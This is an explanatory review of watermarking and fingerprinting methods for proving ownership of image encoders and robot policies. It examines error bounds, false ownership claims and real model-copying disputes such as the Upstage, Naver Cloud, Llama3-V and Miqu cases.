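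The DINOv2 results give detection rates but not accuracy on the new tasks, so it is unknown how useful the derived models were. RandMark's tests on CLIP do measure quality. After five epochs of training for segmentation, the RandMark model scored 0.55 on segmentation and 97 percent of its messages were readable. A model with an older type of mark, which relies on adding noise to the weights, scored 0.46 and lost its mark completely. RandMark's survival therefore can't be explained by its model learning the new task less well than the other model.

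The comparison with fingerprints is less informative. Both fingerprints need a classifier, so Chistyakova and Pautov added an ImageNet classification head to DINOv2 before computing them. IPGuard, for example, records the labels of pictures close to the boundary between two classes. A food segmentation model no longer has those classes, so one would expect a score of zero. The fingerprints also use only the model's outputs, while ActiveMark needs access to its internals. A comparison with SSL-WM, which Lv and colleagues had already applied to CLIP, would have been more demanding.

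One of the fingerprint figures may also come from the wrong dataset. RandMark reports 2.1 percent for ADV-TRA on classification, the same as the earlier paper's figure for pet breeds. But RandMark tested classification on product pictures, where ADV-TRA had scored 12.3 or 70.3 percent, depending on the schedule.

### Do the error bounds hold?

Both papers derive limits on false and missed detections. They state that a model derived from the marked one has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of matching on fewer than 750 of the 1,000 pictures, and that an independent model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on more than 600. The figures are identical, although the two methods would be expected to produce different numbers of wrong bits.

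The derivation begins with r, the probability that a single bit comes out right. For each picture, Chistyakova and Pautov estimate a cautious upper or lower limit for r from a sample of models. They then treat r as the probability that the whole picture matches. But a picture matches only if at least 27 of its 32 bits are right. If the bits are independent, the probability of that is

P(match) = Σⱼ C(32, j) (1 − r)ʲ r³²⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to 5.

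The two probabilities can be far apart:

| Bits that come out right | Matching pictures assumed in the bound | Matching pictures by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 70% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.5% |

Suppose 80 percent of the bits are still correct after fine-tuning. The published calculation gives an expected 800 matching pictures and a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the count falls below 750. The correct expected count is 360, so the owner would almost certainly fail to detect the stolen model. The published bound on missed detections is too low whenever fewer than about 90 percent of the bits remain correct.

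For false detections, the same mistake errs on the safe side. A model that guesses every bit would match on about one picture in 17,700, so even ten matches among 1,000 pictures would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A cut-off of 600 is much stricter than needed to rule out guessing. Whether an owner could safely lower it depends on how often unmarked copies of the same base model match, since they may do better than guessing.

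A second problem is that the derivation treats the 1,000 pictures as independent trials, even though they all pass through the same suspect model and one round of fine-tuning can damage many messages at once. If the decoder no longer fits the model's features, testing more pictures will not help. The relevant uncertainty is how detection varies between different thieves' training runs, and measuring it requires many separately derived models.

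In the ActiveMark results, the copy with 40 percent of its weights pruned matched on 495 pictures, below both cut-offs, so the owner would have classed it as independent. It was one of six derived DINOv2 models in the comparison. If the failure rate were one in a million, as the bound implies, a failure among six models would be almost impossible.

RandMark adds another bound that avoids the first mistake by starting from the observed share of matching pictures instead of the share of correct bits. It still assumes that the pictures are independent. The bound is useful only when the observed share exceeds the cut-off by a safety margin, so it doesn't help with the segmentation model, which matched on exactly 750 pictures, the minimum needed to meet the cut-off.

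### GuardVLA marks a robot policy

A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns commands for a robot. In the experiments by Sun, Wang and colleagues, each command to the robot arm has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper.

An owner can mark such commands without changing the weights. Many policies turn random noise into movements, and in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the owner generates some of that noise from a secret key. To check for the mark, the owner records the robot's movements and searches for the noise that would have produced them. With 16 recorded runs, this detected the mark every time in four combinations of model and robot, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent.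 The verifier needs a record of the runs and the owner's own model, but no access to the suspect model's internals. However, the mark depends on the owner's noise generator, so it is lost if a thief copies the weights, retrains them and supplies ordinary noise.

GuardVLA, the method of Sun and colleagues, puts the mark in the weights instead. The owner chooses a six-bit message, 010101 in the experiments, and uses an image-hiding network E to add it faintly to every training picture:

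x_s = x + E(m_s, x),

where m_s is the message and x the original picture. The owner then trains the policy on these altered pictures with the normal movements as targets. The policy does not learn an unusual movement, but training on pictures with a constant hidden pattern leaves traces in its weights. For π₀.₅, one of the three policies tested, Sun and colleagues distorted the pictures slightly according to a secret pattern instead of adding a message.

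To detect those traces, the owner trains two more policies, one on the original pictures and the other on pictures with random messages other than the secret one. The owner then builds a replacement for the projector, the part that converts image features into a form the policy's language model can process. The owner also replaces the action head with a classifier that estimates the probability that the policy carries the mark.

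If v_c, v_r and v_w are the new projector's outputs for the clean, random-message and marked policies, part of the training loss is

max(d(v_c, v_r) − d(v_c, v_w) + 0.5, 0),

where d is the distance between outputs after scaling them to length 1. This keeps the two unmarked policies close together and pushes the marked one away. A second term trains the classifier to answer "marked" for the marked policy and "unmarked" for the other two.

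To verify the mark, the owner first checks that the suspect policy still performs its tasks, then swaps in the special projector and classifier and averages the classifier's probabilities over many runs. In tests of two of the policies on four groups of simulated tasks, the marked versions scored at least 99.7 percent and publicly released unmarked versions scored at most 0.6 percent. The mark had little consistent effect on how often the robot succeeded.

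### How far did the robot's task change?

Sun and colleagues marked a policy on LIBERO-10, a group of ten simulated household tasks, and then trained it on unmarked pictures from another group, LIBERO-Spatial. Success on the new tasks rose to about 99 percent, which made the derived policy good enough to be worth stealing, and the detection probability stayed near 100 percent throughout.

The change of task is small, though. LIBERO-10 contains longer jobs, such as putting both moka pots on the stove or placing a bowl in a drawer and closing it. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes. Both groups use the same simulated arm, the same two camera views and the same seven-number commands, so the thief does not need a new head. Moving between them is closer to retraining a classifier on new pictures than to turning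 it into a segmentation model. A move to a robot with two arms or different joints would be a much harder test.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the LIBERO-10 tasks but reduced the camera views from two to one. The success rate settled at 85 to 87 percent, and the detection probability again stayed near 100 percent. Removing a camera view changes the input considerably, but not the robot's task or its commands.

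They also give a condition under which the mark must survive fine-tuning:

L · G · S < Δ/2,

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, G the largest gradient, L the detector's greatest sensitivity to a change in the weights, and Δ the gap between its scores for marked and unmarked policies. As with weight marks, the margin has to exceed the drift. But Sun and colleagues do not measure L or G, so the condition explains how a mark could last without predicting whether it will last through a particular transfer.

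False alarms remain a concern despite the near-perfect scores. The replacement projector and classifier have 427 million parameters in one of the models, and the owner trains them to separate just three policies. They could learn accidental differences between those three instead of the effect of the hidden message. This happened when Sun and colleagues used the classifier without the special projector. It gave a publicly released, unmarked policy a 98 percent probability of carrying the mark, and adding the projector reduced this to 0.01 percent. For another policy, they also had to keep the balance between the two loss terms within a narrow range, because values outside it raised the scores of unmarked policies.

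Sun and colleagues pool many scores from the clean and random-message policies and choose a decision threshold that few of them exceed. With 5,000 scores from each policy, their formula would put the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate at about 1.4 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. That estimate covers only new measurements on the same two policies, so it cannot show how often a third company's policy would fail the test.

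The transfer experiment also lacks an unmarked control, because the detection probability after the move to LIBERO-Spatial is given only for the marked policy. Testing an unmarked policy trained on LIBERO-10 and then on LIBERO-Spatial would show whether the detector still gives it low scores after the move.

GuardVLA's check requires someone to replace two parts of the suspect policy with the owner's projector and classifier. Sun and colleagues argue that the suspect's operator could allow this through limited interfaces without handing over all the weights, but they acknowledge that the check is not purely black-box. The rest of the policy must also fit the owner's parts. If the thief moved only the image encoder into a policy with a different language model, the owner has nowhere to connect them.

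## What does a surviving mark prove about ownership?

A score above the decision threshold is evidence about what the suspect model contains. To support an accusation of theft, the owner also needs evidence of where that model came from, who made the original and what permission the suspect model's user had.

### Four separate claims

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
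| The suspect model contains the mark | A score that unmarked controls don't reach | An innocent model may score high for another reason |
| It descends from the base model | A mark that only the base model carried, matching weights, shared errors | Both may descend from a third model, or the mark may have passed through the base model's answers |
| The accuser made the base model | Dated commitments, training records | The accuser may have copied or adapted somebody else's model |
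| The use was unauthorised | Licences, contracts, access records | The user may have had permission |

A mark is direct evidence only that the suspect model contains it. It is good evidence that the suspect model was derived from the base model if the mark could not have come from anywhere else. If the owner can connect the mark to a name and a date, it also helps to show who made the base model. A network's weights don't show whether its user had a licence.

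The difference between proving descent and proving theft matters most for popular base models. Suppose a company marks an encoder and licenses it to 500 customers, each of whom builds a product on it. A perfect check would find the mark in all 500 products and in any product built by a thief, so finding the mark would prove that a product descends from the encoder but not that its maker stole it. Adi and colleagues worried about this kind of market, where buyers might pass a model on in breach of their licence. The company could check whether the suspect is on its customer list, or give each customer a copy with a different mark. Different marks would show whose copy had leaked, but not whether the customer or an intruder leaked it.

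Training records are the natural evidence for who made the base model. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat parts of the training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, point out that such records help only if the original and suspect models are identical, and that researchers later forged such records with less computation than the real training required.

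### How to rule out chance

Lukas and colleagues found that the papers proposing the marks they tested gave no method for setting a decision threshold, so they derived thresholds from unmarked models. For each type of mark they generated 100 random keys, each with 100 bits or trigger images. They tested every key on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 unmarked ImageNet classifiers, fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches, and put the threshold where 5 percent of that distribution lies above it. Some of the results, in percent of bits or labels that match:

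| Mark | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight mark of the 2017 type | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Abstract pictures with random labels | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| Photographs with random noise, all given one label | 48.7 | 2.3 |
| Slightly distorted photographs with true labels | 53.3 | 71.6 |

Random guessing explains the figures for the weight mark and the random labels. With ten classes, an unmarked classifier should match 10 of 100 random labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The top 5 percent of a normal distribution begins 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which is 14.9 matches. For a 100-bit weight mark, the same calculation gives 58.2 percent of bits matching.

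The normal distribution fits badly when matches are rare. On ImageNet, one matching picture out of 100 passes a threshold of 0.7 percent. A classifier that guesses among 1,000 classes gets at least one match about 10 percent of the time, which is twice the intended error rate.

When every trigger has the same chosen label, the score expected from random guessing does not predict how an unmarked model will score. The CIFAR-10 threshold for noisy photographs is probably high because an unmarked network tends to put most of them into one class, which will sometimes be the chosen one. An innocent developer can also raise a model's score without any contact with the owner. Lukas and colleagues give the example of the distorted photographs, which a company's model will classify correctly if the company has trained it to resist such distortions.

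An error level of 5 percent was adequate for comparing removal attacks, but it is far too loose for an accusation, because one innocent model in 20 would appear to carry the mark. For a 256-bit weight mark, that error level would require about 142 matching bits, while the standard of Yao and colleagues requires 227.

### Why a new task needs its own controls

For the same trigger set of abstract pictures, the threshold is more than 20 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues conclude that an owner has to derive a threshold for each model and dataset. Moving a model to a new task changes both, along with the model's head. For instance, unmarked models' responses to Wu and colleagues' corner pattern varied widely with the encoder and the new task.

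A useful control for a stolen traffic-sign recogniser would therefore be another traffic-sign recogniser, built from an unmarked encoder of the same design. The examiner would add the same kind of head, train the same layers on the same kind of sign pictures, and run the owner's check with the owner's actual key. If the check includes a repair, such as the retraining on old classes that Li and colleagues used without such a control, the unmarked models have to go through it too. If the owner started from a public encoder, some of the controls should start from it as well.

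The number of controls limits how low a false-alarm rate the owner can demonstrate. If none of 30 independent controls gives a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It takes 59 controls without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. In the tests by Lukas and colleagues, training a network took about one hour on CIFAR-10 and 100 hours on ImageNet. Training 299 networks on one graphics processor would therefore take about 12 days for CIFAR-10 and more than three years for ImageNet.

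An owner can also try other random keys on the suspect model itself, which takes less work. This works with random patterns for image encoders and with weight marks. It does not work directly for checks that use a decoder or head trained by the owner, because each substitute key would need its own trained decoder or head.

### Evidence fixed before the dispute

All these calculations assume that the owner chose the key without looking at the suspect model. An accuser who chooses the key after seeing the model can fit it to any network. Fan and colleagues did this when they found a second key for a marked network. Publishing a commitment to the key before any dispute, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, prevents this.

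Adi and colleagues define two protections a scheme should offer against false ownership claims. Unforgeability means someone who has seen the published commitment, but not its contents, cannot use it to claim the model. Non-trivial ownership means nobody can prepare a key in advance that will match models they have never seen.

Liu and colleagues add a verifiable date. In their version, the commitment covers the accuser's identity, the accuser's model, the trigger images and the labels. A judge then makes four checks:

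1. The accuser's own model gives the chosen answers.
2. The suspect model gives them too.
3. The commitment matches the material that the accuser now presents.
4. Its date is earlier than that of any commitment the suspect has made.

A dated commitment shows that the accuser had the model by that date, but not that the accuser built it. If the real developer has not registered the model, a thief can register it first. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment, so this protection came too late for models already in circulation.

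An accuser can also make many valid commitments and reveal only the one that best matches the suspect model. If each key has a 5 percent false-positive rate, somebody who registers 20 random keys has a 64 percent chance that at least one matches a given innocent model. A registry would have to count each party's commitments, and the judge would have to tighten the threshold accordingly. The commitment should include the threshold and any trained decoder, as well as any saved head, because otherwise the accuser could choose them later.

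### False claims that carry an honest date

Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can meet all four checks without having had any contact with the suspect model. The attack uses adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such pictures often fool other classifiers as well. The accuser trains a model F_A and several others, F₁ to Fₙ, on data similar to what the suspect will use. Starting from an ordinary photograph with true label y, the accuser adjusts the picture x to increase

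ℓ(F_A(x), y) + (1/n) Σₖ ℓ(Fₖ(x), y),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels. The wrong answer that results becomes the "chosen" label, and the accuser registers 100 such pictures and waits.

The next table shows how often independent models gave the chosen answers under the rules of Adi and colleagues' scheme. These suspects had different architectures and training data from the accuser's model, though Liu and colleagues could not be certain of this for the commercial service. The thresholds come from the highest score among independent models, the lowest score among fine-tuned copies, and the midpoint between them.

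| Innocent suspect | Score of the false claim | Highest independent model | Midpoint | Lowest real copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 10% | 29% | 48% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 15% | 23.5% | 32% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a face-analysis service | 68.4% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59% |

False ownership claims passed the midpoint threshold in all six ownership tests, but failed the strictest threshold in two of the six on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Making a trigger set took less than 20 minutes, not counting time spent on the extra models. An accuser whose model had only 75 percent accuracy could still pass the midpoint thresholds against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.3 percent accuracy.

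The score of 94.3 percent is higher than the 72 percent that Adi and colleagues got from their best genuine derived model after a change of task. It would also pass their formal verification, which all three of their transferred models failed, because the error rate it implies is below the roughly 11 percent that the accuser's model has on ordinary pictures. A change of task makes the threshold harder to set because the true mark fades, and a threshold low enough to detect it lets in more false claims.

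In these experiments, the suspect models do the same task as the accuser's model. An accuser would find it harder to prepare pictures for a task they didn't know in advance. But the forgery of Wu and colleagues' mark showed that a pattern computed from an encoder can disturb classifiers for many tasks, so a new task does not reliably protect the accused.

Control models that have no watermark can expose a false ownership claim if the judge tests the accuser's own pictures on them. Random keys, like those of Lukas and colleagues, show only how an honest accuser's key would behave. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim that "proves" all of them stolen. They warn that an accuser could bring repeated disputes to learn how those models respond, so the judge would have to limit disputes or charge for them. The defence also depends on when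 the accuser made the pictures, because an accuser who can query the suspect model first can make pictures that work only on that model.

Another proposal is for the judge to supply the trigger set. Supplying only the labels would probably be enough, provided the judge draws them at random after the owner has committed to the pictures. The owner could not then tailor the pictures to the labels, and any model that had never been trained on those labels would match them only by luck. Either arrangement requires every owner to deal with the judge before release, even if no dispute follows.

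The accused can protect themselves against a false claim by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the false claim's score from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, which is still above the midpoint threshold, and reduced the model's accuracy by about three points.

Liu and colleagues leave weight marks out of their attack because such marks need access to the weights and because earlier work had removed them. A random weight key with an early date is hard to abuse, since a forger would have needed the weights before they existed. But the key must be random. An accuser who could choose it freely might exploit a regularity that all networks of one design share, such as weights that are nearly always positive. Deriving the key from a hash function, as NeuralMark does, largely prevents this.

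### Fingerprints and the question of who came first

Among fingerprints, which identify a model without a planted mark, the closest match to a stolen encoder with a new head is the method of Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, which asks which of several known encoders a classifier was built on. For an ordinary photograph x and a candidate encoder g, it searches for a second picture x′ that minimises

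‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂.

The search starts from plain grey, so x′ often looks like an abstract pattern, but the encoder gives it almost the same features as the photograph. Any head on that encoder should give both pictures the same label. The examiner sends 100 such pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the most matching labels, provided at least 30 percent of its pairs match. The minimum is higher for tasks with few classes.

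Chen, Shen and colleagues built 126 classifiers by combining seven public image encoders, which they kept frozen, with six new tasks and three kinds of head. The method identified the right encoder every time, using only the classifiers' top labels. Ten pairs per candidate were enough in 95 percent of cases.

That record comes from an easier problem than a court would face, because the right encoder was always among the candidates. The researchers also tested 18 classifiers built on an encoder outside the list and 36 built without transfer. The method returned "none" for 13 of the 18 and 31 of the 36. It wrongly attributed the other 10, nearly one in five of the 54, to an encoder on the list.

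Tasks with few classes cause many accidental matches. Classifiers built on VGG16 to distinguish dogs from cats gave matching labels to 66 to 86 percent of the pairs made for a related network, VGG19. With 100 classes, the figure was 4 to 13 percent. To reduce accidental matches, Chen, Shen and colleagues drop all matches on the most common label and require at least seven other matches. Their calculation then rules out, at the 1 percent level, a classifier that divides its inputs into classes at random. This is a weaker comparison than one with an unmarked control, because an independent sign recogniser doesn't classify at random.

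Fine-tuning weakens the fingerprint, especially in networks with batch normalisation. When the researchers retrained all layers with an added penalty for staying close to the original features, the method identified only 7 of 21 encoders, down from all 21 before. Guessing would have identified three. The retrained classifiers were slightly more accurate than the unprotected ones, so a thief could do this without losing accuracy.

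A more basic objection is that similar features don't show which of two encoders was derived from the other, or whether both came from a public model. Chen, Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when they modified three public encoders to carry a backdoor and then built classifiers on the original and modified versions. With all six encoders as candidates, the method identified the correct one for 19 of 27 classifiers built on modified encoders and 15 of 27 built on originals. The hardest part was telling an original encoder from its modified version, which is the question in an ownership dispute.

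As Lv and colleagues object, anyone who holds an encoder can compute a fingerprint from it, so the accuser needs a dated commitment here too. Even that may not be enough, because an accuser can register test samples designed to transfer to other people's models, as *FIT-Print* (2025) describes. In its tests of three fingerprinting methods, such samples made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as reused ones did, or closer. *FIT-Print* proposes requiring the samples to produce a signature fixed in advance, instead of just similar outputs from two models.

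### From suspicion to inspection

At first, an owner can usually see only the answers that a suspect service returns. A black-box check at this stage needs to justify a closer look, not prove theft, so a fairly loose threshold is acceptable as long as the owner doesn't publish the result as an accusation. The result would be harder to dispute if a neutral party sent the queries and kept the log.

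The next step is to get access to the weights, which the suspect may grant, a contract may provide for, or a court may order. A neutral examiner could then receive the suspect's file and the owner's key without showing either to the other side. The examiner should run the same inputs through the model in the file and the public service to check that they are the same model. The owner's key should stay secret because a suspect who learns the trigger set can use it to train the mark out of the model. Adi and colleagues therefore distinguish verification by a trusted third party, who sees the key, from an interactive protocol in which the owner proves the claim without revealing it.

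The Korean company Upstage voluntarily disclosed training records in January 2026. The head of a rival company had claimed that Upstage's language model Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8 percent similarity between certain LayerNorm parameters, which are scale factors inside the network. Digital Today reported that the next day Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and called the similarity a statistical illusion.

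The arithmetic supports Upstage. Developers normally start LayerNorm scale factors at 1, and training tends to leave them positive. For two unrelated lists of numbers with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²).

If these parameters vary by 18 percent around their mean, two models with no shared origin will still have a similarity of 96.8 percent. *Solar vs GLM*, a re-analysis from the accusing side, also concluded that the structure of these parameters inflates the similarity between models. A comparison with a few unrelated language models would have revealed the problem before the accusation.

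### What decided real disputes

A second case in the same Korean programme, which required models built from scratch, did involve a reused encoder. Analysts compared the image encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think with the one in Alibaba's open Qwen model. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent, and the Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the Pearson correlation was also high. This is stronger evidence than Upstage's accuser had, because Pearson correlation subtracts the mean first, which removes the inflation that a nonzero mean can cause in cosine similarity.

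Naver Cloud acknowledged using the encoder, and the government eliminated the company from the programme for lack of originality, as Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reported. An official quoted in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* said that using outside encoders is common and that the objection was to keeping the weights frozen. The encoder's origin was certain, but the dispute was about the competition's rules and did not require a finding of theft, since Alibaba had released the model openly.

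The 2024 dispute over Llama3-V centred on something close to an accidental trigger set. After two Stanford students and a colleague released this image-and-text model, social media users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) lists similar code with some variables renamed and the same tokenizer, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined. Llama3-V could also read characters on ancient bamboo slips, which the Chinese team had spent months scanning and labelling by hand.

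SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that the team had never published those data, and that Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua told reporters even the errors were the same. Shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers, because two good models should both get the right answers but would not be expected to make the same mistakes. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that the students admitted their architecture was "very similar" and apologised. MiniCPM was open source, so this complaint, too, was about credit rather than a stolen file.

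Miqu, a language model that surfaced on the forum 4chan in early 2024, did carry a deliberate watermark. Users suspected that the model came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirming that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old model. Mensch didn't describe the watermark or say whether it had helped to identify the customer, so the public evidence of ownership was Mistral's own confirmation.

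Miqu also shows that some of the four claims can be true when others are not. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral had trained Miqu from Meta's Llama 2. A mark in Llama 2 would have proved that Miqu descended from Meta's model, but Meta had released that model for others to build on. If Mistral had added its own mark, that mark would have proved descent from Mistral's version, which was leaked without authorisation.

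Most of the prominent accusations of 2026 concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers and never holds its weights, so the evidence differs from that in a case of stolen weights. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek and MiniMax in February, it cited more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In July, researchers objected that US officials had offered no evidence for a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In September, the Chinese robotics company JoyIn said it had begun legal action against OpenAI over alleged distillation (Wright, 2026, *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*).

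News coverage of these disputes reports no court ruling on a hidden mark in a model, though it can miss decisions that appear only in court databases. It is therefore hard to predict how much weight a court would give a mark. US federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, and for most marks nobody has measured that rate on models moved to a new task.
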